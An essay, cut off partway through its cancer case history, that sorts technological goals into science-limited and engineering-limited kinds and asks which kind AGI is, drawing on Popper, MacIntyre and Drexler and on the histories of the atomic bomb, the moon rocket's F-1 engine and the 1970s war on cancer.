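# Science-limited and engineering-limited technological goals, and which kind AGI is

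## What the distinction says and why it matters for forecasts

The atomic bomb and a cure for cancer are the usual examples of two kinds of technological goal. Physicists had understood nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus, since the late 1930s, and the United States had built a weapon from it by 1945. In his 1971 State of the Union speech, President Nixon called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom" to be turned on cancer (quoted in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*). The effort was funded but did not produce a cure. *Moonshot Science* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) attributes much of the difference to how well scientists understood the basic science when each effort began. The bomb's designers had a solid theory of fission, while biologists learned much of what they now know about the genes and mutations behind tumours only after Nixon's speech.

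A goal is engineering-limited if people know its governing principles when the effort starts, and the remaining work is design, testing, production and funding. It is science-limited if nobody can reach it, or even plan it in detail, until someone discovers one of its governing principles. A governing principle is the knowledge that lets a builder predict which designs will work before building them.

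Suppose a town in an earthquake zone wants a second bridge over its river. Before construction starts, engineers can calculate the loads and reject any design that would collapse. If the town also wants a week's warning of the next big earthquake, no contractor can honestly bid for the job, because seismologists know of no signal that reliably comes before one. The town can still pay for instruments and seismologists, who might find a signal next year, but there might be none to find.

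The key part of the definition is that results can be predicted before anything is built. In March 1940, before anyone had built a bomb or a plant to make its fuel, the physicists Frisch and Peierls (1940), working in Britain, calculated in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that a uranium "super-bomb" would release about as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. NASA could make similar predictions about reaching the moon. In Fortune (2016), a writer from the cancer field credits the space programme's success to models of gravity's effect on launches, landings and human tissue, from which engineers could work out what tools they needed. The writer complains that cancer research has no such models.

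Whether a goal is science-limited or engineering-limited depends on the date, not on whether it belongs to physics or biology. Sequencing the human genome was a biological goal, but it was engineering-limited by the 1990s because, as Casadevall and Fang point out, scientists already knew that DNA carries heredity, understood its double-helical structure and had several techniques for reading it. People wanted to fly to the moon for centuries before Newton, when the goal was science-limited in the strictest sense. By 1961, when President Kennedy set the target, it had become what The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Curing cancer more complex than a 'moonshot'* (2016) describes as a "clearly defined engineering problem".

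### A list of tasks, a budget and a date

Whether a goal is science-limited or engineering-limited should matter for forecasts because someone who knows the governing principle can list the remaining work, estimate its cost and add up the time, none of which is possible without that knowledge.

The early papers on the atomic bomb contain a list of open questions, a budget and a date. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account, lists the questions that guided the work from the summer of 1940: whether a chain reaction was possible under any circumstances, whether the isotope uranium-235 could be separated on a large scale, and whether the other materials could be obtained in sufficient purity and quantity. A year later, the MAUD Committee, the British group that studied the bomb, estimated that a plant producing about a kilogram of uranium-235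 a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost around £5 million. The Nuclear Museum reproduces the committee's report. The committee also estimated that a bomb could be ready in approximately two years, according to a government history at OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office.

These estimates were rough. In November 1941 a committee under the American physicist Arthur Compton put the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that would explode, between 2 and 100 kilograms, and the cost of separating the isotope at $50–100 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. An American report of 1941 in the National Security Archive puts the destructive effect of a kilogram at about 30 tons of TNT, while the British figures imply roughly 160. The report's forecast of bombs within three or four years was closer to the truth than the British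 forecast of two. So even with a known principle, estimates of particular numbers could be off by a factor of several. But these errors all concerned identifiable quantities, and the committees knew which measurements would reduce them.

Smyth's first question, whether a chain reaction would work at all, was still open in the summer of 1940, so a strict reader could say that the bomb was then waiting on science. I think most physicists would find it more natural to say that researchers already knew from the theory what to test and what each result would mean. Still, the line between a missing principle and a missing number inside a known theory is not sharp, and people who classify past projects have to use judgement.

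Cancer research in 1971 had no counterpart to these papers. Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push* reports that Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, compared the plan to attempting a moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Congress voted money for research, but nobody could say how much it would take to reach a cure. People can still announce a date when a basic principle is missing. Nautilus' *Cancer Isn't a Logic Problem* reports that Microsoft said it would "solve" cancer by 2026. Nobody could have reached such a date by adding up the remaining steps, because nobody could have listed them.

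The distinction between science-limited and engineering-limited goals concerns how well people can plan. Estimating how long they will wait takes a further argument or a good deal of evidence. A science-limited goal is not necessarily distant, since the missing discovery may come next month, and an engineering-limited goal can remain unmet for a century if nobody will pay for it.

### AGI as a thing to forecast

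Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Definitions differ in details that can change the forecast. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A system that could do every task but cost ten times a human's salary would not meet this definition, and reducing its cost might take only engineering, even if building it had required new science.

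Some people think AGI has already arrived. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with its model Astra, released in September 2026. Musser collected reactions for Scientific American in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came years earlier, with the first language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Ben Goertzel, who helped found the field of AGI research, has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the field, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first.

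The argument continued in November, after a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had used the company's model Claude to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere, a skill that most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), researchers have no agreed threshold for either AGI or superintelligence.

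If Agüera y Arcas is right about what "AGI" means, it already exists and there is nothing left to forecast. Most forecasters use more demanding definitions, under which the question is still open. Inc. Russia reported that in the same month Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. That leaves a 35% chance that AGI will not arrive by then, so he does not think it already has.

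### Which past technologies AGI resembles

One way to forecast something that has never happened is to look at how similar things went. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to guide the forecast. A builder who wants to know how long a kitchen will take can check how long the last twenty took, and may do better that way than by imagining each step. No one has built AGI before, so the forecaster has to decide which past cases it resembles.

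Davidson tried four reference classes: ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, the transformative technologies that such fields were pursuing in 2020, technologies that changed the nature of work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. His reviewers proposed others, including "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, turning lead cheaply into gold and flying to the moon. That last class illustrates the difficulty. People have flown to the moon but have not become immortal, and the obvious difference is that Newton's laws and rocketry were available for the moon flight.

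The choice of reference class greatly affects the forecast. Davidson considers the first of his four classes the most relevant, but even within it he could argue for odds of success in the first year of effort as low as 1 in 3,000 or as high as 1 in 50. In his simplest model, with everything else fixed, the low figure gives about a 0.5% chance of AGI by 2036 and the high one about 12%. He regards these numbers as merely suggestive and notes that scientific fields vary in how often they succeed. None of his four classes separates goals by whether people knew the governing principle at the start. The range for "ambitious technologies" may be so wide because the class includes both bombs and cancer cures.

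Sorting goals into these two kinds could change the hazard rate that a forecaster assigns to them. A hazard rate is the chance that a goal is reached in the next year, given that it has not been reached yet. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide to Davidson's model, describes the model's target as a rate of this kind, the probability of AGI next year if there is no AGI so far. Davidson uses data from the research project AI Impacts to estimate that mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of settling an open conjecture in the next year of research. If that rate held steady, a new conjecture would have about an 11% chance of being solved within 20 years, and an even chance only after nearly 120.

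The hazard rate for the town's bridge is close to zero in the first year, while the foundations are going in, and very high in the year the contractor has promised to open it. The rate rises with each completed task, and an observer can track that rise. The search for an earthquake signal might have the same low rate in its fortieth year as in its first, because observers can't tell from a year without a discovery how much is left to discover. If someone did find the signal, the rate would jump, because engineers can plan the construction of a detector network. A science-limited goal therefore requires waiting first for a discovery and then for the engineering, and ordinary project planning covers only the second wait.

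We would expect this if the distinction is sound. A forecaster who accepts it and groups AGI with the atomic bomb will look at budgets, factories and the pace of construction, and will remember that about five years passed between the Frisch-Peierls memorandum and a working weapon. One who groups AGI with curing cancer will remember the 55 years since Nixon's speech and be suspicious of any particular date, early or late.

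### Two questions

Casadevall and Fang's examples suggest that the distinction predicts how long a goal takes, but Casadevall and Fang already knew the outcomes when they wrote. Once a project has succeeded, it is easy to conclude that the science must have been ready. A fair test would sort goals by what people knew at the start, before looking at how long they took. That sorting can be difficult, as it is for AIDS drugs, which Casadevall and Fang count as a success built on earlier science. Doctors reported the first cases in 1981, when nobody knew the cause. Researchers discovered the virus, HIV, in 1983, and the first antiretroviral treatment arrived in 1987, using a compound that chemists had first made in 1964 as a cancer drug. By the strict definition, the goal was science-limited for two years, yet the whole wait was six. Decades of work on related viruses had evidently brought the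 missing discovery within reach, but sorting goals into two categories doesn't show how close a discovery is.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, classes AGI as a science-limited goal. It names six problems, from planning at several levels of detail to learning from video, on which it says large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have made no progress. It concludes that the date of AGI is hard to predict because progress in basic science is hard to predict. The opposite view is that researchers already have the methods they need and can reach AGI through larger models, more data and steady refinement. On an intermediate view, most of the abilities that make up AGI need only more engineering, but one or two still require a scientific discovery, and the date of AGI would depend on when those discoveries are made.

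## Conceptual arguments: can undiscovered science be scheduled?

If AGI still needs one or two discoveries, its date depends on when people make them, and some philosophers have argued on logical grounds that nobody can know that. Karl Popper made the best-known version of the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking historicism, his name for theories such as Marx's that claim to find laws of historical development and to predict the future from them. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from Popper's preface, where it has five steps:

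1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicists have a mistaken aim, and historicism collapses.

Steps 1 and 2 are the premises, and the argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper supported it by pointing out that if knowledge grows at all, people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. He said he also had a formal proof, which he published only in 1982. That proof was meant to show that no scientist or calculating machine can "predict, by scientific methods, its own future results", according to naimisha_forest's blog post *Can we predict the future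 course of history?*, which quotes the preface. McDonough gives the example of Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and the farming knowledge of his day. He could not have known how much people would later learn about producing food.

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), makes the same point with a story he credits to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just done it. To predict an invention you have to say what it is, and with a radically new concept, that amounts to inventing it. MacIntyre concludes that physicists can predict a good deal about nature but cannot predict the radically new concepts of future physics.

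The word "radically" limits the argument a good deal. People imagined flying machines long before anyone could build one, and MacIntyre replies that anyone who knows what a bird and a machine are can combine the two ideas. AGI seems to be a similar concept, since everyone is familiar with intelligence and machines. The argument therefore can't show that AGI itself is unpredictable, and at most applies to whatever unknown principle AGI might still need.

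### Predicting what a discovery will be and predicting when it will come

The Stone Age forecaster invented the wheel himself by describing it. If he had predicted only that someone would find an easier way to move heavy stones within ten years, he could have been right without inventing anything.

MacIntyre comes close to this point in a later example. A chess player has an identical twin who always makes the same endgame moves. If the player is told that his twin faced the same position yesterday, he can predict that he will make the same move as his twin, but not that he will move the knight. Whether someone can predict an event may depend on how they describe it, and this applies to discoveries too. In 1982 a doctor could sensibly have predicted that researchers would find the cause of AIDS, as they did the next year, but no doctor could have predicted that they would find HIV in particular.

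Popper's step 2 is ambiguous in the same way. "How scientific knowledge will grow" can mean what scientists will learn or how fast they will learn it. Popper's reason, that people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow, applies only to the first meaning. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Davidson's forecast of how often mathematicians settle open conjectures likewise did not require knowing what any of the proofs would contain.

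MacIntyre also argues that the future of mathematics is unpredictable, but the theorem he relies on does not show this. A program that predicted which unproved statements mathematicians would prove within ten years would have to pick out statements that are provable but not yet proved. The logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure can sort all the statements of a system rich enough for arithmetic into provable and unprovable. But MacIntyre requires the program to identify only some of the provable statements, and Church's result does not exclude that. A program could in principle search through every proof up to a given length and find the short ones. It would then have made the discoveries as well as predicted them, which is the wheel problem again, but a forecaster who wants only the number of new proofs does not need such a program.

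The insurer can estimate a rate from records of thousands of similar houses. Someone estimating when a particular missing principle will be found, however, has to rely on records of other discoveries, which may have been much easier or harder. Earthquakes may have no warning signal to find, in which case the true rate of discovery is zero. So a forecaster cannot schedule a discovery, only give odds on when it will happen, and those odds will usually be spread over decades.

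Popper's argument mostly does not apply to engineering-limited goals, because the people pursuing them already have the principle they need. Popper claimed to have refuted only predictions of developments that new knowledge may influence. Decisions that people have not yet made, which MacIntyre treats as a separate source of unpredictability, can still make an engineering-limited goal hard to schedule. If the town council has not voted to fund its second bridge, no engineer can give a completion date.

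### What known physics can tell a forecaster

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), has tried to work out how much a forecaster can learn from existing science. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his account of "exploratory engineering". An exploratory engineer sketches a design, as engineers do at the start of a project, but only to show that people with better tools could build something at least that capable. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking techniques or experience to build a large rocket, but physicists understood rocket propulsion well enough for the Russian theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky to show that rockets could leave the Earth. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* reproduces a passage in which Drexler contrasts the "timeless implications of known physical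 law" with the "time-bound consequences of human actions". A forecaster can work out from known law what people could build, but not when they will build it or what new laws they will discover.

Drexler applied the method to the assembler, a molecular machine that would put atoms together in almost any stable arrangement. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he defends the idea against several objections from physics. One is that heat makes molecules vibrate, which might make such machines too unreliable to use. He answers that the machinery that copies DNA in some cells works at ordinary temperatures and makes less than one error in 100 billion operations. Cells are full of working molecular machines, so the laws of nature evidently allow them.

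But Drexler also predicted that these developments would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years". His arguments about heat and atoms provide no basis for that range, and exploratory engineering sets aside time-bound forecasts of this kind. Counted from 1986, the range runs from 1996, which passed without any assemblers, to 2036. Drexler named genetic engineering and biotechnology as first steps and expected each step to bring the next within reach, but he could expect this without knowing what the later steps were.

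For a goal to be engineering-limited, therefore, its builders need to know which designs will work and how to make them, not just that the goal is physically possible. Human brains are good evidence that the laws of nature allow intelligence, and cells are good evidence that they allow molecular machines, but nobody can yet work out a design for AGI by studying a brain.

### Problems that yield to a technological fix

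Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, and Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, took up the more practical question of where a government should expect research money to bring quick results. Nelson had already written about how unevenly human know-how has advanced across different needs. In "Three rules for technological fixes", a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he and Sarewitz compared vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have studied both extensively but have made far more progress in vaccination.

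ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out their conditions:

- The technology largely embodies the link of cause and effect between the problem and its solution.
- People can judge its effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria.
- Researchers already have a standardised technical core to improve.

A vaccine does almost everything needed to prevent a disease, so it works well even in a badly run health system. Some people have opposed vaccines from the beginning, but they have found the results hard to dispute. Teaching children to read has no comparable technology. Sarewitz and Nelson write that no teaching method has won lasting or widespread acceptance, and that there is no compelling evidence that results have improved, even over a century.

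When a problem does not meet these conditions, they advise governments not to promise success in the short or medium term, and to describe the research as creating fundamental knowledge, with success possible only in the long term and a significant chance of failure. That description would largely fit a science-limited goal too. Yaqub (2015) attributes much of the difference in how fast sectors change to the uneven growth of knowledge, but part of it to politics and society, so slow progress does not prove that a principle is missing.

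Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe the three rules as a broad heuristic and recast them as a formal procedure for screening technologies. It is hard to tell from a contrast between two examples how often the rules would pick the wrong project. Unlike the definition of an engineering-limited goal, the rules also don't require anyone to understand why the technical core works. Sarewitz and Nelson point out that the first vaccine, more than two centuries ago, came from empiricism and folk wisdom, not from basic research.

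### Devices that came before their theory

The main objection to the whole distinction rests on cases like vaccines and the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of mines from 1712, and engineers improved it greatly over the following century. In the 1770s John Smeaton built a small experimental engine, varied its parts and running conditions one at a time, and roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design. Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Since nobody in 1770 knew the principle governing an engine's efficiency, a better engine was not an engineering-limited goal. But it was not science-limited either, because Smeaton reached it without anyone discovering the principle.

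Engineers also produce knowledge of their own, as Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who turned to history, argued in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). One of his cases is the propeller research that William Durand and Everett Lesley began at Stanford in 1916, when theory was not accurate enough for choosing a propeller. Durand and Lesley made sets of model propellers that varied systematically in features such as blade pitch, and measured how each performed in a wind tunnel. Designers could then use the data to match a propeller to an aeroplane. Vincenti calls this method parameter variation, and engineers can use it without a theory of why one shape does better than another.

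The line is no easier to draw by starting from a definition of science. Some philosophers define science as the search for theoretical and explanatory knowledge. *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship* (2019) objects that a strict reading of this definition would exclude a lot of accepted science, including taxonomy and much observation and experiment.

The definitions used here avoid part of this problem, because a governing principle can come from an engineer as well as a physicist. Durand and Lesley's data count as such a principle within the range of shapes and speeds they tested. The two categories still don't cover the period before anyone has such data, when people make progress by trial and error.

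So it makes sense to add a third category for goals that people can reach by trial and measurement without a governing theory. Medicine has many examples, including goitre, a swelling of the neck that was once very common in Switzerland. Experimental History's *Who's got the guts to go to the moon?*, an opinion essay, recounts that around 1900 the leading theories blamed microbes or racial degeneration, and medical authorities rejected the idea that patients lacked iodine. A country doctor, Otto Bayard, gave some of his patients iodine anyway and cured them. Nelson likewise considers basic knowledge of the body only one source of medical progress, alongside better technology and learning by doing.

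Trial and error doesn't always work. Nelson's slides, *The uneven evolution of human know how*, list what a field needs to advance rapidly. Practitioners must be able to get reliable results from their present methods and repeat them in somewhat different settings. They also need clear, stable criteria for better performance, and must be able to learn from controlled experiments and simple models. Nelson treats a strong underlying science separately from these requirements, as something that helps people experiment fruitfully.

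It is easier to predict when a goal of this third kind will be reached than when a discovery will be made, but harder than to predict when a construction project will finish. Observers can watch performance improve from one trial to the next, but without a theory they can't tell where the improvement will stop. Smeaton couldn't calculate the maximum efficiency of a steam engine, a limit that Carnot's theory later supplied. Much of AI research may belong in this category, since researchers can fit scaling laws (formulas that predict a larger model's error) without fully understanding why they hold.

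### Tests to apply before the outcome is known

The arguments so far suggest three questions that people can ask about a goal while they are still working towards it.

| Question | Engineering-limited | Trial and measurement | Science-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people diagnose a failure? | Usually, and theory suggests the repair | They can see which version did worse, but often not why | Rarely |
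| Does a small version predict a large one? | Yes, by calculation | Yes, near the range already measured | Nobody has a small version, or its results don't carry over |
| Can people list the remaining tasks? | Yes, with rough costs | They can list the next trials, but not how many they will need | They can list only lines of research |

If a model of a bridge buckles, engineers can find the overloaded part and strengthen it. When a seismologist predicts an earthquake and none comes, the signal may have been the wrong one, the instruments may have been too coarse, or there may be no signal, so the seismologist has little idea what to try next.

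Small versions are most useful when people can check them against the real thing. Durand and Lesley compared their wind-tunnel models with propellers in flight. *Knowledge Accumulation and the Development of Poliomyelitis Vaccines* describes how polio researchers built up reliable knowledge in stages from the laboratory to the field, moving back and forth between stages, with the help of suitable instruments, skills and organisations. In cancer research, by contrast, many drugs that cure mice fail in patients. Even a good match at one scale is weaker evidence the further a forecaster extrapolates from it.

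The progress a project reports can help show whether its remaining tasks are known. Experimental History imagines a 1960s web page on the moon programme, which would have reported that engineers had built a rocket. The Cancer Moonshot, run by the NIH, the American government's medical research agency, started with $1.8 billion over seven years, and one of the first achievements it advertises is more than 2,000 papers. The essay blames a lack of seriousness, but a missing scientific principle would explain the papers just as well, because researchers who don't know the steps to a cure can't report completing them.

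Experts can also list the required work confidently and still leave out something nobody has thought of. One check is to have several experts write lists separately and see whether they agree. Another is to keep the lists and see a few years later how much of the work people had to do was on them. A large goal such as AGI may also need a separate answer for each part.

### How hindsight misclassifies goals

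People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. It is a serious problem here because textbooks include the principle behind a successful project but omit the false starts, so the steps that worked look like a plan. MacIntyre notes that people may always be able to explain a discovery afterwards, even if they could not have predicted it. For example, physicists' doubts in 1940 about whether a chain reaction was possible are hard to take seriously if you know about Hiroshima.

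Experimental History proposes that funders counter this bias by asking whether they would have supported Katalin Karikó before she became famous. Before she won a Nobel Prize for her work on mRNA vaccines, she had trouble getting grants, and her bosses at the University of Pennsylvania denied her promotions and called her "not of faculty quality". Someone who first heard of mRNA vaccines during the pandemic, when companies were producing them by the million, could easily mistake them for a pure engineering success.

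Hindsight can also make the distinction look more useful than it is. If people call goals engineering-limited because they succeeded and science-limited because they are still unmet, engineering-limited goals will appear to take less time even if the distinction has no predictive value. People can also mislabel a goal before it is met. In 1900, after decades of failure, someone might have called goitre science-limited, although doctors already had the right idea and only needed to try it.

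Documents written before anyone knew the result only partly correct for hindsight, because today's readers know that the bomb worked. But a memorandum from 1940 or a budget request from 1971 at least records what people thought they still had to find out.

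## Case histories: the bomb, the moon landing, cancer and fusion

Records from the time show fairly well what people knew when they began work on the atomic bomb, the moon landing, a cure for cancer and fusion power, and what they had to find out along the way. Because these four cases are famous, they are a poor guide to how often each kind of goal comes up. They are more useful for checking whether the labels "science-limited" and "engineering-limited" still fit when each case is examined in detail.

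### The atomic bomb

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist in London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each could set off another atom, and the number of reactions would double at every step. In 1934 he applied for a patent that described the idea and mentioned explosions, and he later handed it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know of an element that would behave this way. He tried several, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping.

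That same month, in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium in 1934 and almost certainly split it without noticing.

A bomb also needed secondary neutrons, which a nucleus releases when it splits. The reaction dies out unless, on average, at least one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus. In spring 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris and Fermi's and Szilárd's groups in New York found that each fission releases two or more. *The atomic bomb* (2026) traces the Frisch-Peierls memorandum back to Szilárd's idea and the Paris experiments.

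The next question was how much uranium a bomb would need. Neutrons appear throughout a lump of uranium but escape through its surface, so a small lump loses too many to keep the reaction going. Rudolf Peierls derived a formula for the critical mass in 1939, and for natural uranium it gave a mass of tons. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) describes how Frisch then asked him about pure uranium-235, the light isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. In early 1940 they calculated that its critical mass was about 600 grams.

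The true critical mass for a bare sphere of uranium-235 is 46 kilograms. Mark Chadwick explains in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) that Frisch and Peierls used the wrong value for the fission cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron. They took it as 10 barns (a barn is the unit physicists use for such tiny areas), while the best modern value for fast neutrons is 1.2 barns. James Chadwick, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, soon realised that 10 barns was too high. He knew of an American measurement that implied about 0.4 barns, but he suspected that this was too low, since the nucleus has an area of about 1.7 barns. He set up a programme at Liverpool's cyclotron to measure the cross-section properly.

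The memorandum's most important number was therefore wrong by a factor of almost 80. The conclusion still held, because an aeroplane can carry 46 kilograms. James Chadwick also knew from theory which number to doubt, in which direction, and what to measure. By October 1941 he was telling American visitors that pure uranium-235 would give a 99% chance of an explosive reaction.

German physicists had the same theory but made much less progress with it, which suggests that knowing a principle doesn't help people who haven't worked out its implications. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016) reports that an anonymous paper for the German army in 1942 put the critical mass between 10 and 100 kilograms. Yet when Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he doubted that the bomb was nuclear, because he thought it would need two tons of uranium-235 and couldn't imagine the Americans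 obtaining that much.

The bomb project still had to learn a great deal, mostly about plutonium. Chemists at Berkeley had discovered it only in December 1940, and by 1942 they had purified about two millionths of a gram. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and General Leslie Groves pursued it alongside uranium because a reactor could make it in bulk and separating it chemically from uranium was far easier than separating two isotopes. Mark Chadwick notes that even in 1943 physicists could only guess at many of its properties. The uncertainty in important nuclear measurements often exceeded 25–50% at the start of the project, but by 1945 the Los Alamos groups had reduced it in many cases to 5–10%. The first Los Alamos estimates of the critical masses were close to the final ones, partly because several errors happened to cancel out.

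The designers had planned to use a gun for both uranium and plutonium, firing one piece of metal into another so that together they exceeded the critical mass. The worst surprise came in the spring of 1944, when Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos measured the first reactor-made plutonium and found far too many spontaneous fissions. The earliest samples had come from cyclotrons and were almost pure plutonium-239. In a reactor, where neutrons are much more abundant, some of the plutonium-239 atoms absorb an extra neutron and become plutonium-240, which often splits without any neutron hitting it. In a gun, the stray neutrons from these fissions would start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still approaching each other, and the bomb would blow itself apart after releasing only a small fraction of its energy.

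No gun could fire fast enough to avoid this, so in July 1944 Oppenheimer abandoned the plutonium gun and reorganised the laboratory around implosion. In an implosion bomb, a shell of explosives squeezes the ball of plutonium inside it from all sides within millionths of a second. Seth Neddermeyer had proposed the method in 1943, but few colleagues had taken it seriously. Implosion depended on the physics of shock waves, which was old but unfamiliar to most nuclear physicists. Peierls, whom *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (2021) describes as an expert in shock hydrodynamics, came to Los Alamos in 1944 to lead one of the theoretical groups. The laboratory tested an implosion bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. It did not test the uranium gun bomb before the air force dropped it on Hiroshima.

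"Engineering-limited" describes the bomb well from about 1940 onwards, though the work still included a fair amount of research. The 1944 measurement revealed something no one knew when the project started, and that fact ruined a design. But physicists could tell at once what it meant, and they already had a rough idea of what to do instead. Groves was also paying for uranium at the same time, so if implosion had failed, the United States would still have built bombs, but fewer of them and more slowly.

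### The moon landing

In May 1961, when Kennedy set the goal of landing on the moon by the end of the decade, engineers already had Newton's laws, a theory of rocket propulsion and experience building ballistic missiles. They had also been working since the mid-1950s on the F-1, the engine that would lift the Saturn V moon rocket. Each F-1 produced about 1.5 million pounds of thrust, and the rocket's first stage used five.

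The F-1 rocket engine was prone to destroying itself through combustion instability. Fuel and liquid oxygen enter a rocket's combustion chamber through an injector, a plate full of small holes. If the pressure rises slightly at one spot, the propellants there may burn faster, which raises the pressure further. When these surges are in time with sound waves bouncing around the chamber, they strengthen the waves, much as well-timed pushes drive a swing higher. Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, describe 44 injector tests between January 1959 and May 1960, of which 20 became unstable spontaneously. The pressure swings were well over 100% of the average chamber pressure, and they burned the face of the injector each time.

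After several more failures, engineers began an all-out effort called Project First in October 1962. Its aims were to deliver a stable engine on schedule and to find out what makes any engine of this type stable. Over the next four years they ran about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the F-1's development. They tried 14 basic patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, which are metal dividers that stand up from the injector and break up waves moving across it.

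The team also began to trigger disturbances deliberately rather than waiting for instability to appear. According to NASA, they set off a small bomb inside the running engine to see whether the baffles would calm it. The charge they settled on held less than a gram of powder but produced a pressure jump about as large as the average chamber pressure. If the disturbance died away quickly, the design passed. This gave the engineers a clear measure of success and let them compare injectors. The engine qualified for crewed flight in September 1966, and 65 engines of this type later flew on 13 Saturn V rockets without any instability.

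Project First achieved its first aim much more fully than its second. Almost 30 years later, Oefelein and Yang still complain that too little is known about the basic mechanisms, and they consider the records of full-scale tests the best information available to designers. By the strict definition, one of the most important parts of the moon rocket was not engineering-limited. Its builders reached a stable design by trial and measurement, and theory couldn't have assured them in 1962 that they would find one.

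The engineers did have unusually good conditions for trial and error. Tests took seconds, failures destroyed hardware but didn't kill anyone, and engineers could test at full size instead of relying on small models. They also knew that smaller engines of the same type ran stably. People may be able to plan how to reach a goal even without a theory for one part of it, if they can test that part quickly and often.

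Soviet engineers knew the same physics and tried to avoid the problem by putting 30 smaller engines on the first stage of their moon rocket, the N1. They never fired the complete first stage on the ground before launching it, and all four launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed. If historians had only the Soviet programme to go on, they might now often cite the moon landing as a goal that was mistaken for an engineering problem.

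### Cancer from 1969

On 9 December 1969, less than five months after the first moon landing, the New York Times ran a full-page advertisement headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." Richard Rettig tells its story in *Cancer Crusade* (1977). Luke Quinn, a lobbyist, wrote it for a group of campaigners around the philanthropist Mary Lasker. It quoted Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society: "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber said the country lacked only the will, the money and the planning that had put a man on the moon. The advertisement proposed to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday in 1976.

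Politicians took up the date in 1970, when both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976. Rettig remarks that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute or the American Cancer Society called this preposterous, and that scientists kept quiet too. Senator Ralph Yarborough, who set up the advisory panel behind the National Cancer Act, recalled experts testifying that a billion dollars a year would be enough to find the cause and the cure within a decade. Nixon signed the act on 23 December 1971.

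In February 1971, in the middle of this campaign, Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* warned that there was "no cure in sight" and that biologists were only just unravelling the basic nature of the disease. Researchers were excited about an enzyme that Howard Temin and David Baltimore had found the year before, which lets certain viruses copy their genes from RNA into DNA. They soon detected similar activity in the blood cells of leukaemia patients, and many hoped that viruses were the main cause of human cancer. But another group had already found such activity in normal tissue, and Temin himself said it would take "fantastic luck" for a useful treatment to come immediately.

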